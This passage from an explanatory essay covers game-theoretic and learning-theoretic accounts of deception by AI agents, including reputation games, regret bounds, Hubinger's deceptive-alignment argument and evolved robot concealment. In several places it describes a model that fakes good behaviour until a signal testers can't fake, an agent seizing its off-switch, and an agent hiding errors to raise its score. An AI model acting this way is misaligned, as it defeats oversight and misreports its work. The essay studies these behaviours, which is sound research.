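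In tests on this game and on a zero-sum game, the defence led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation by deeper agents. A deceiver that knows about the detector could still cheat by amounts small enough to look normal, so the method probably limits deception more than it prevents it. It can also raise false alarms. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive detector might explain some suspicious and conspiratorial thinking in people, who can come to see deceit everywhere without modelling anyone's mind in much depth. A learner with such a detector would treat honest partners as opponents, and its refusals and threats would give them less reason to stay honest.

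## Repeated dealings between general learners

A partner who withdraws trust after a lie can make honesty pay, as long as the two expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose a lie gains g once. With probability p the other side catches it, and the liar then loses h in every later round. Each round counts for less than the one before by a factor of δ, which can stand for impatience or for the chance that the relationship continues. Losing h in every later round then costs h(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = δ·h/(1 − δ) in today's terms, so a lie is unprofitable when:

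g ≤ p · δ · h/(1 − δ)

With g = 5, h = 1 and p = 0.5, the right-hand side is 4.5 at δ = 0.9, so the learner does better by lying. At δ = 0.95 it is 9.5, so the learner does better by being honest. The switch comes at δ = 10/11, or about 0.91. If δ is the chance of another round, the relationship lasts ten rounds on average at δ = 0.9 and twenty at δ = 0.95.

The same condition covers habitual lying, because a liar who gets away with it faces an identical choice in the next round. Even at δ = 0.95, lying is the better strategy once the chance of getting caught falls below about 26%, and an undetectable lie is always the better strategy. A learner that aims only for low external regret ignores the condition's right-hand side, because external regret doesn't account for how others react.

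The formula takes the punishment for granted. Whether anyone will actually impose it depends on what both sides expect of each other.

### Many stable outcomes

Suppose that in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A "grim" player cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Someone who defects against a grim player gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, because the grim player always notices. Cooperating is therefore at least as good once the discount factor δ reaches one half. The threat to defect forever is credible, because defecting is the best response to someone who will defect forever. So two grim players are in equilibrium, and they cooperate throughout. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium,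 however patient they are.

These are two of many possibilities. The folk theorem states roughly that if the players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game can produce can arise in some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Suppose Alice always cooperates, while Bob defects in every fourth round. Bob averages (3 × 2 + 3)/4 = 2.25 and Alice averages (3 × 2 + 0)/4 = 1.5. If Bob would answer any defection by Alice with permanent defection, a patient Alice will put up with this. Similarly, a client may put up with an adviser who lies a quarter of the time if the only alternative is no advice.

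In *Learning to Forgive*, Norman (2006) calls this abundance of equilibria an "embarrassment of riches". Patience makes honest dealing possible, along with many kinds of dishonest dealing.

### Reputations built to be spent

If both players know which round is last, the threat of punishment seems to fail. A defection in the last round can't be punished later, so both players defect then, whatever has happened before. That leaves nothing to deter a defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

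In 1982, the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that a little doubt about the other player's character changes this. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts separately reached a similar result. Muthukumar (2020), in *Learning from an unknown environment*, recounts Kreps and Wilson's original case, in which an established firm faces a series of possible competitors. If the competitors think the firm might be a type that always fights, even a firm that would rather not fight has reason to act aggressively early on to deter later entrants.

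The same reasoning applies to honesty. Suppose an adviser meets ten clients in turn, each of whom knows the adviser's record. A client gains 1 by trusting honest advice, loses 1 by trusting a lie, and gets 0 by walking away. The adviser earns 1 when a client trusts honest advice, 2 when a client trusts a lie, and 0 otherwise. The first client thinks there is a 1% chance that the adviser would never lie and a 99% chance that it maximises its earnings.

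A strategic adviser will lie to the last client, so that client trusts only an adviser who is at least 50% likely to be honest by nature. The client before that needs only 25%, because a strategic adviser will sometimes be honest to improve its reputation for the last round. The required probability halves with each additional client remaining, so with seven left it is 1/128, which is below 1%. In equilibrium, the strategic adviser is always honest with the first three clients, may lie from the fourth on, and lies to the last if that client trusts it. With a hundred clients, it is honest with the first 93.

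Until then, its record is identical to that of an adviser who would never lie. Those 93 clients get honest advice, but later clients cannot tell from that record which type of adviser they face.

A reputation can also leave a long-lived player worse off than having none. Muthukumar describes a result by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in which this can happen when people suspect that the player is a bad type, see its actions only imperfectly, and respond unfavourably.

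### What an informed player reveals

These reputation results assume that everyone shares a prior. Muthukumar wanted explicit strategies that work without a shared prior. In her model, a leader meets a long series of followers, each of whom plays once and cares only about that round. The leader knows what the followers want, while they can see the history of play but don't know what the leader wants.

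One of her examples is a security game. In each round, a defender guards one of two targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. The defender gets 1 if she guards the target that is attacked, 0 if the attacker hits target 1 unguarded, and −2 if the attacker hits target 2 unguarded. Attackers choose target 1 if they think the defender guards it no more than half the time. If the defender could commit publicly, she would guard target 1 exactly half the time. Attackers would then always choose it, and she would average 0.5, her Stackelberg value.

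She can do better against naive attackers who assume she will guard each target as often as she has in the past. She guards target 1 in odd rounds and target 2 in even rounds. Before each odd round, she has guarded target 1 no more than half the time, so the attacker chooses target 1, which she is about to guard. Before each even round, she has guarded target 1 more often than target 2, so the attacker chooses target 2, which she is about to guard. She gets 1 every time. But attackers who look for patterns will notice the alternation and always hit the unguarded target, which gives her an average of −1.

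Muthukumar also considers followers whose forecasts are calibrated, meaning that when they predict an action with 30% probability, it happens about 30% of the time. She proves that no leader can do better than the Stackelberg value against them in the long run. The leader can approach that value by being easy to learn about. In the security game, the defender chooses at random in each round, guarding target 1 with a probability that stays below one half but approaches it as her record grows, from roughly 0.4 in round 100 to 0.49 in round 10,000. Attackers who believe her record are right to do so, and her average shortfall from the Stackelberg value after T rounds is roughly proportional to 1/√T.

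This is the sense in which Muthukumar concludes that an informed player has an incentive to reveal her information to a learner. However, the information the leader reveals is her policy, which can itself be misleading. In another of Muthukumar's examples, taken from work on persuasion by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a third of defendants are guilty and a prosecutor knows which ones. She calls all the guilty defendants and half of the innocent ones guilty. A defendant she calls guilty is then guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for a judge to convict. She therefore gets convictions for two thirds of all defendants, twice as many as are guilty.

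The prosecutor builds the track record this requires by calling innocent defendants guilty less often at first, then slowly raising the rate towards one half. The judges learn her policy accurately, but she still misleads them about individual defendants, much as an optimal bluffer in poker misleads an opponent who knows how often she bluffs. If she alternates between true and false reports on innocent defendants, judges who notice the pattern will convict only a sixth of all defendants.

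The followers' learning rule therefore determines whether the leader benefits from deceiving them about its policy. Muthukumar acknowledges that her strategies aren't yet a full equilibrium of the repeated game. They also rely on the leader knowing the followers' payoffs, which a general learner wouldn't know at the start.

### Two learners that must predict each other

When both sides are learning, each has to predict a learner that is adapting to it. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a known repeated game can still learn to predict each other, and that they end up close to an equilibrium. The main condition is that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the other players actually follow.

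Small sets of policies can meet this condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes prisoner's dilemma players who consider only variations on the grim policy. Each variation cooperates until a certain round and then defects, or defects sooner if anyone else does. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to when the other will start defecting, one of these variations is a best response. For example, a player who is nearly sure that the other will first defect in round 10 does best to defect in round 9.

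General learners can't restrict themselves in this way, so they run into the non-realizability problem that motivated infra-Bayesianism. A learner's hypotheses must all be simpler than the learner itself, so if Bob is as complex as Alice, neither one's policy is among the other's hypotheses. If they tried running each other's programs instead, Alice would simulate Bob simulating Alice, and neither calculation would ever finish.

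Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein addressed the problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) by giving the players access to a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers whether a program's chance of outputting A is greater than some number p, even if the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly if the chance is above or below p, but it can answer at random if the chance is exactly p.

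The random answers prevent the paradox that a perfect self-model would create. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own output will be A with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the prediction. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs A with probability exactly one half, which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

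With such an oracle, there is a set of policies that includes every computable policy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about that set. Two equally complex learners can then each give the other's policy some probability. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, point out that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They provide the missing proof that Bayesian players with suitable priors over this set approach an equilibrium in known repeated games.

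If the players don't know the game, ordinary Bayesian agents can keep playing poorly because their beliefs imply that exploring is too risky. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts on it for a while. In any computable game, the probability that each of these agents is playing close to a best response approaches 1 over time.

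No real agent could run these policies exactly. They are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce better and better approximations, but there is no way to tell how good the current one is. The players must also share an oracle. Many oracles are possible, so separate designers would have to make the same arbitrary choice. The qualifier "close to" an equilibrium also matters, because Levy (2015) showed in *Limits to Rational Learning* that play between Kalai and Lehrer's learners may never come to resemble any exact equilibrium.

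Even if all of this worked perfectly, it wouldn't favour honesty, because the folk theorem still applies. Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that two Thompson samplers won't necessarily learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

Norman's result is more encouraging. His players each adopt a hypothesis about how the others behave and test it statistically against what they see. If they are conservative enough about the hypotheses they adopt, they spend almost all their time near efficient, forgiving equilibria.

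### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Kosoy has proposed another way for learners to reach efficient outcomes, which doesn't require a shared oracle or matching priors. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* develops the idea from a draft of hers. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the other players and repeats these steps:

1. It finds the hypotheses that are consistent with everything it has seen.
2. It keeps the ones that promise the highest reward.
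3. It picks one of these at random, weighted by its prior.
4. It works out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
5. It follows this policy until something happens that the hypothesis rules out, and then starts again.

A hypothesis here is a small machine with a finite number of states. For each state and each action by the agent, it lists the possible responses without giving their probabilities. It "promises" the reward that the agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true, so the agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis, as infra-Bayesian agents do. But the agent is as optimistic as the evidence allows when it chooses between hypotheses. One hypothesis on the list permits any response, so nothing can contradict it and the agent never runs out of hypotheses.

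In the prisoner's dilemma, the most attractive hypothesis is that the other player always cooperates. An agent that believes this can defect every time and get 3. Two such agents therefore both start by defecting, and each discovers at once that its hypothesis was wrong. They move on to slightly less ambitious hypotheses, in which the other player lets them defect most of the time. These fail too, and the agents' demands keep falling until they are compatible. Here are some possible stages, with the same payoffs as before:

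| Alice's demand | Bob's demand | Can both get what they demand? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | No |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | No |
| 2 | 2 | Yes, if both always cooperate |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | Yes, if Bob defects in every fourth round |
| 1 | 2.5 | Yes, if Bob defects in every second round |

If the agents have similar priors, their demands fall at a similar rate and they may well settle on mutual cooperation. If Alice has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses than Bob, she runs out of them sooner and probably ends up letting him exploit her some of the time. If she has far fewer, her demand may drop to 1 while Bob's is still high. The most likely result is then permanent mutual defection, because the hypothesis that permits anything is so simple that she will probably adopt it.

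A stubborn agent can therefore get more than its partner, but if it is too stubborn, both may lose. This gives designers some reason to build agents that concede slowly.

Agents with compatible demands must also start cooperating at the same moment. For this, the proposal relies on "password" hypotheses, which predict that if an agent plays a particular sequence of moves, the others will then cooperate for as long as it does. Two agents that finish their passwords in the same round both start cooperating, and each sees its hypothesis confirmed. With two actions there are 2ⁿ passwords of length n, so agents that allow long passwords have a great many to try. If the lengths vary enough, the two should eventually finish together by chance, but by then they may have wrongly discarded useful passwords because the other agent wasn't ready.

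### What is proved and what is conjectured

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves two propositions. The first is that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least about the payoff guaranteed under that hypothesis. The agent always acts on the remaining hypothesis with the highest guaranteed payoff, and it never discards a true one, so the payoff guaranteed under its current hypothesis is at least as high as under the true one. The agent gets roughly that payoff for as long as the current hypothesis survives, so each false hypothesis causes only a limited loss. The total loss is also limited because the agent's list of hypotheses is finite. The second proposition extends this result to an infinite class of hypotheses by letting the list grow as the agent becomes more patient.

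The hypothesis that permits any response is always true, so in the prisoner's dilemma the agent is guaranteed an average payoff of about 1. That protects it from exploitation, but an agent that always defected would be equally safe. The case for expecting cooperation depends on two conjectures. One is that if a single outcome is best for everyone, the agents will find it, given enough passwords of varied lengths. The other is that either two agents will end up close to a Pareto-efficient outcome, where neither can do better without the other doing worse, or one will fall back on its safest strategy and the other will respond as well as it can.

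Kosoy herself calls the argument informal and says there isn't yet even a rigorous conjecture. She also thinks the agents seem to proceed by trial and error, without learning how the other player thinks.

The propositions assume that the agent uses this particular algorithm and knows the rules of the game, including its own rewards. They cover only hypotheses without probabilities, so the agent can't represent a partner who cooperates with 95% probability, except through the hypothesis that permits anything.

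They also assume that the environment is resettable, meaning that the agent can always get back to the starting state, whatever it has done. A grim player violates this assumption. A haggling agent opens by defecting, so it would gain 3 in the first round and could never get more than 1 again. People who never forgive a first betrayal would be just as unsuitable as partners. Unlike the formula for honesty, the agent doesn't weigh the gain from a betrayal against the lasting loss. It tries exploitation first because the hypothesis that exploitation works predicts the highest payoff.

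With more than two players, bargaining can leave someone out. In one example, three players each name a partner. If two name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, all three get 1/3. Every player starts by trying for the 5/12, and eventually two of them settle on naming each other. If all three are equally likely to be left out, each has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18, less than the 1/3 they would get if nobody paired up.

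Haggling also provides little evidence about lying, because the players have no private information to lie about. They see every move, and although they may not know each other's rewards, the algorithm doesn't use those rewards. The opening defections exploit the other player without deceiving anyone. Defection could go undetected if, for example, one player were a seller who described goods that the buyer couldn't check. The buyer's hypothesis that the descriptions were true might then survive every round, and the seller would have no reason to lower its demands.

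## Whether a performance guarantee rules out deception

The results about haggling limit how much reward an agent can lose, but they don't describe how it behaves along the way. Kosoy's wider research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, tries to get conclusions about behaviour out of limits like these. The argument is indirect:

1. Choose an objective on which an agent that deceives people or escapes their control would score badly.
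2. Prove a regret bound, which limits how far the agent's score can fall short of the best possible.
3. Conclude that the agent won't deceive people or escape their control, because that would break the bound.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sets out this reasoning in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), using the example of an agent that might seize control of its own off-switch. If seizing the switch would cause a greater loss than the bound allows, an agent that satisfies the bound won't do it.

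How much deception a regret bound rules out depends on the size of the bound, the number of rounds, and the loss from each deception. Suppose an agent loses half a point, compared with the best policy, each time it deceives someone. Over 10,000 rounds, an average regret of 0.01 allows a total loss of 100 points, so the agent could still deceive people 200 times. The bound rules out habitual deception, but it would rule out every deception only if the agent lost more than 100 points for a single one.

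Byrnes can't identify a flaw in the argument, but he finds it suspiciously easy. He thinks getting a capable agent to accept correction is a very hard problem, and here a solution seems to appear without any discussion of the problem. Kosoy replied by comparing the argument to cryptography. A cryptographer who assumes that a function is hard to reverse can prove a protocol safe from every attack the model allows, without listing any of them. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she acknowledges that such a proof only moves the problem to its assumptions, which designers would still have to check in the real system. For example, a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is easy to guess.

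Byrnes's more specific objection is that the bound may be impossible to prove. Suppose agents of some type go wrong whenever they revise their model of the world, because their goals refer to concepts they no longer use. If this lowers their scores, no general proof can show that such agents score well. A proof could cover only agents with a built-in fix, so researchers would have to find the fix first.

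He also doubts that updating probabilities over a list of hypotheses will produce a very capable learner. To invent new concepts, he argues, a learner has to try out lines of thought, set itself subgoals and learn which kinds of thinking are useful. A process that plans this way might work out that controlling its off-switch would help it keep learning. Kosoy agreed that learners need this ability and said she was trying to formalise it, but she denied having a particular class of algorithms in mind. In her view, any reasonable reinforcement learner must have vanishing regret relative to some natural prior. She thinks this includes today's neural networks, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for them.

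This part of the dispute is about whether anyone can prove a strong enough bound. If someone did, the agent would avoid whatever the objective penalises heavily.

### What a bound leaves out

A performance guarantee covers only the stated objective, and some objectives reward an agent for causing false beliefs. The installation agent scores 2.2 points more on average when it hides errors. Its regret therefore grows each time it logs errors honestly, so proving that its regret is low would also prove that it nearly always hides them.

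Kosoy proposed an objective meant to avoid this. Her Hippocratic principle is that an AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. In her suggested algorithm, the user regularly forecasts how likely they are to succeed or fail without further help. The AI learns what the user tends to do and how the forecasts change afterwards. It then samples a few plans, say five, that the user might have followed anyway, and carries out the one it expects to leave the user most optimistic.

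Choosing whatever makes the user optimistic could lead the AI to flatter her, so it is limited to things she might have done herself. Byrnes accepts that if the AI's predictions are accurate, it will be no more manipulative than the user working alone. But this protection weakens as the AI samples more plans. If 1% of the plans she might make are disastrous but look attractive, the chance that a sample of five includes at least one of them is about 5%. With a sample of 1,000, it is almost 100%.

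Regret bounds also fail when the learner can make an irreversible mistake, which learning theorists call a trap. An adversary might, for example, judge the learner forever by its first action. Kosoy considers traps an especially serious problem when there are other agents, because those agents have memories. An agent that has lied to someone can't go back to a state in which that person never heard the lie.

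Kosoy's remedy is to let a human make some of the decisions. The AI and the human share the same set of actions, and at each step the AI either acts or delegates to the human. Kosoy assumes that the human avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action. The AI takes only actions it is fairly confident the human could take in the same situation, and it delegates less and less as it learns. She proved a regret bound for this arrangement that holds even when the environment contains traps. An assistant that learned this way from someone who never tells a ruinous lie wouldn't tell one either, but it could still copy that person's smaller lies.

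Even without traps, a bound may take effect too late to be useful. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after entering a secret 40-bit string. The environment is very simple to describe, but the agent may need about a trillion attempts.

The remaining gap is the assumption that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. An infra-Bayesian agent still needs a weaker form of this assumption, that the truth lies inside one of its sets. Suppose an agent tells two clients incompatible stories, and under all its hypotheses clients never talk to each other. A bound proved for those hypotheses doesn't cover what happens if the clients do talk.

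### A deceiver inside the learner

A Bayesian agent can also become deceptive if one of its hypotheses models a planner with its own aims. The planner predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve those aims. Kosoy told Byrnes that this is how a Bayesian learner shows inner misalignment, in which some process inside a learner pursues a different goal from the one its designers use to score it.

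Bayes' rule can't expose such a hypothesis in advance. Suppose it starts with four times the weight of the true hypothesis, and the two make identical predictions for 1,000 rounds. The ratio of their weights doesn't change, so the malign hypothesis is still four times as likely as the true one in round 1,001, when it falsely predicts that a harmful action is safe. Its weight collapses only after the learner has taken that action. If scores run from 0 to 1, one bad round lowers the average by less than 0.001, so a bound on average regret may still hold.

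In a neural network, the equivalent would be a planner that emerged inside the network during training. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, discusses this in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A deceptively aligned model has some other goal and behaves well in training to keep that goal from being changed. The installation agent doesn't fit this description, because it hides errors to raise its score and has no further plan.

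Hubinger assumes very thorough training, in which designers keep adding situations that expose wrong goals until the model fully understands what they want. A model could then behave perfectly because it shares their goals, because it wants to find out what they want and do it, or because it wants something else and is waiting for a chance to pursue it. These models behave identically in training, so which one training produces depends on the method's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

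More testing may not help tell the models apart. A deceptive model could wait for a signal that testers can't fake, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody has factored. Hubinger also expects that retraining a model caught deceiving its designers would probably make it more careful instead of more honest.

Hubinger thinks that simplicity favours the deceptive model. Both models need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals. An honest model's goal has to specify what the designers want, or at least where to find it, while a deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and work out the required behaviour as it goes along. If this makes the deceptive model's description 10 bits shorter, a bias towards simplicity would favour it by about 1,000 to 1 (2¹⁰). Hubinger thinks designers might be able to overcome a 10-bit gap,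 but a gap of 10,000 bits could require fundamental changes to training. He doesn't know how large the gap is.

A bias towards fast computation would favour honesty, since a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning. But Hubinger doubts that developers will rely on such a bias, because he thinks it produces models that generalise poorly.

Others put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1% for systems trained as language models are, first to predict text and then on human feedback. They disagree with Hubinger about the order in which a model learns things. Hubinger expects a model to start with crude goals, like those of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it had to collect was always there. He thinks the model will understand its training before those goals become accurate. The others think a language model already understands instructions and ethical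 norms before it has any significant goals, so further training only has to give it goals based on concepts it already has. Hubinger thinks it is hard to instill the correct goals because many others are nearly right. For example, a model might learn to obey whatever appears on a certain computer instead of the person typing.

The other main dispute is about how a model would come to have long-term goals. Hubinger sees this as a small change with a large benefit, because a model that understands its training and starts to care about collecting coins in the distant future immediately has a reason to behave perfectly now. His critics reply that training makes tiny adjustments and favours those that improve the score immediately. Caring about coins slightly further ahead doesn't give the model enough reason to behave perfectly now, they argue, so the first steps towards a long-term goal bring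 no benefit.

This seems a real obstacle to Hubinger's account as long as nobody trains models directly for long-term goals, but developers who want agents to carry out long projects have reason to do so. The critics accept this, but expect such training to come after the model has learned to pursue the right goal, when it would have nothing to hide. Neither side has measured a probability. Hubinger calls his own account a simplified story, and the 1% figure is a judgement about how several uncertain steps combine.

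### Acting only where the models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use worst-case reasoning in a way that guards against a malign hypothesis. Their learner imitates a mentor and can ask the mentor to make any decision. It doesn't trust its single best model of the mentor. In each round, it does the following:

1. It ranks its models by their current probability.
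2. It keeps a model if that model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of the model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. It uses the probability left over to ask the mentor.

Suppose the mentor is an adviser, and a client asks an awkward question. The learner has three models of what the adviser would do. Model C is correct, but A and B started with more weight and have predicted her behaviour equally well so far.

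| Model | Probability of model | Tells the truth | Stays silent | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

With α = 0.05, the learner keeps all three models. It tells the truth with probability 0.2, stays silent with probability 0.1, and asks the adviser with probability 0.7. It never lies on its own initiative, because model C rules this out despite having only a tenth of the weight. With α = 0.2, the learner drops model C and lies half the time without asking the adviser.

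Asking also teaches the learner which models are wrong. If α is 0.05 and the same question keeps coming up, A drops out after three honest answers from the adviser, and B after five. The learner then copies C and no longer needs to ask.

The method depends on keeping the true model. If w is that model's initial probability, the chance that the learner never drops it is at least 1 − α/w. In the example, α = 0.05 guarantees only a 50% chance, while α = 0.001 guarantees 99%. Let dₜ be the total gap in round t between the mentor's action probabilities and those with which the learner acts on its own. As long as the learner keeps the true model, Cohen and colleagues proved that:

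E[Σₜ dₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12) / (1 − α/w)

Here |A| is the number of actions. Since the sum is finite, the gap has to shrink over time. While the true model is in the set, the gap also equals the probability of asking, so the mentor's workload shrinks too.

But the bound can be enormous. For the three actions in the example and α = 0.001, it is about 760 billion, so the learner could ask for help in each of the first 760 billion rounds without exceeding it. In practice, the learner can ask far less often. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent with three fussy clients, using about half a million possible models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever quit.

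Another theorem limits the probability of harmful events. If the mentor would never tell a certain lie, the learner won't tell it either, as long as the true model remains in the set. The limit is much weaker for events that the mentor might cause very rarely. In the example with α = 0.001, the limit is below 100% only if the mentor's own probability of causing the event has thousands of zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

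All of this assumes realisability, meaning that one of the learner's models describes the mentor exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption is often infeasible to satisfy. They also have no general method for estimating w, which designers need to choose α. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a learner with a dishonest mentor will learn to be dishonest.

It is also unclear how to apply the method to neural networks, because training produces a single network instead of a ranked list of models. Developers could train several networks from different random starting points and let the system act only when the networks agree. But networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they could all have the same flaw.

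### Pessimism about anything new

An imitator can't be expected to do much better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier described an agent that pursues reward and can surpass its mentor. It selects models of the world, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the maximin policy over those models, so it is the kind of agent the original worry is about.

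Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent needs a mentor. At each step it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do if both were correct. It asks the mentor to act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They don't bound how long this takes, because traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general.

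Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, imagine a model that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can count against this model. If the agent has kept it, then causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Let v be the initial probability of this doom-laden model. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most:

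(1 − β)/v

If v is 0.0001, an agent with β = 0.999999 has at most a 1% chance of setting the precedent. With β = 0.95, the formula gives an upper bound of 500, which doesn't limit the chance because a probability can't exceed 1.

The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it. It could be the first time the agent deceives its supervisor. But a program has to be able to recognise the event from the record of actions and observations within a limited time. Whether a statement deceives someone depends on what that person believes, and the record may not contain enough information to tell.

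The protection also ends once there is a precedent. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. If heads is a profitable lie and tails is the truth, the agent would end up lying more often than its mentor, who lies half the time.

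This agent is an idealisation that computers could run only with very simple sets of models. Like the imitator's guarantees, its guarantees assume that one of its models is true. Within those limits, the guarantees show that maximin discourages new kinds of deception but leaves the agent free to exploit familiar ones.

### Training on the worst situations

Designers can also use worst-case reasoning when training an agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. This needn't involve deception, but it matters here because Hubinger's account of deceptive alignment starts with a model that has learned an inaccurate goal.

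In their illustration, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. It could learn to look for the cheese or just to go to the corner. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of the training mazes, and a mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0 in those mazes instead of 1. Its average training score is 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best may produce this mouse. If the cheese is somewhere else in 90% of the mazes the mouse meets after training, its average score there is 0.9 below the best possible.

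Minimax-regret training lets an adversary choose the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best achievable score, and trains the mouse to make that shortfall as small as possible. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary picks only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which makes the shortfall 1, so training rejects this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training gets within 0.02 of the minimax-regret optimum, the mouse will score within 0.02 of the best possible average on any mixture of the permitted mazes it meets after training.

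An adversary that just minimised the mouse's score would be less useful. It could choose a maze where walls surround the cheese, so every mouse would score 0 and training couldn't favour good goals over bad ones. An adversary that maximised regret would gain nothing by choosing that maze, because even the best mouse would score 0 there, making the regret 0.

In grid-world experiments, agents trained on a fixed distribution of mazes learned the wrong goal. Existing methods that approximate minimax regret were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, but they still sometimes produced misgeneralisation. The approach also depends on whether designers can create the situations that expose a wrong goal and reward the agent correctly in them. If the score depends on what a supervisor believes, as it does for the installation agent, training on the worst situations could reinforce deception.

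Minimax regret is therefore most useful while a model's goals are still forming, when training in the right situations can correct them. It offers less protection against a model that is already deceptively aligned, because such a model would behave perfectly in every situation the adversary could construct. The theorem would still cover the model's later behaviour in situations of the same kind. But if the model is waiting for a signal its trainers can't fake, the theorem doesn't cover the situation in which that signal appears.

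## What agents trained in games have learned

Researchers still disagree about whether training would ever produce the deceptively aligned model that Hubinger describes. But they have often trained agents that misled a rival, a partner or a test, usually without asking for deception. These experiments are good evidence that a learner finds whatever works. They are weaker evidence about worst-case reasoning, because few of the agents optimised a worst-case objective. The poker and Stratego programs came closest, since they learned policies that hold up against strong opponents. Most of the others maximised an average score or out-reproduced their rivals. Each agent was trained for a particular game or task, so none was a general learner.

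### Robots that stopped giving away food

Some of the older examples come from evolution instead of reinforcement learning. Floreano and Keller explain the method in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010). A string of bits, the genome, sets the connection strengths in a robot's small neural network. The first genomes are random. Researchers score each robot on its task, recombine the genomes of the best ones with a few mutations, and repeat this for up to several hundred generations. The robots don't learn during their lives, so a misleading behavior spreads only if the robots that have it score better.

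In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) used this method to study signals. Small colonies of robots looked for food in an arena that also contained identical-looking poison. Colonies that could signal visually did significantly better, according to *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*. But Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) note in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* that robots competing for food evolved deceptive signals, which harmed their opponents and so reduced competition for the food.

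In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied information that robots give away by accident. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* describes how groups of ten robots competed for food. Each could emit blue light and see the others' light through a camera. Within a few generations, the robots became good at finding food but still flashed at random. Once most of them had gathered around the food, even random flashing revealed its location, and each newcomer increased the competition.

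Discover reports that after about 500 generations, around 60% of the robots never lit up near food, while around 10% lit up there most of the time. Their reactions to light had also diverged, with a third strongly drawn to it and another third repelled.

A robot that goes dark near food conceals the food's location, but it doesn't send a false signal. Concealment also becomes less useful as more robots do it. If every robot went dark near food, light would no longer lead others there, robots would have no reason to follow it, and a robot that flashed would lose nothing. This may be why some robots kept flashing.

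A trick may not last if the other side is evolving as well. Floreano and Keller describe 80 predator and 80 prey robots that evolved together. Predators scored by catching prey quickly and prey by staying free. In one run, the predators evolved to back up against a wall and wait. Their bodies reflected less infrared light than the white walls did, so prey racing along the wall sensed them too late. Some generations later, the prey switched to spinning on the spot and backing away from any predator they sensed, which made the ambush much less useful. None of the strategies that appeared in these experiments was stable.

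### Organisms that played dead

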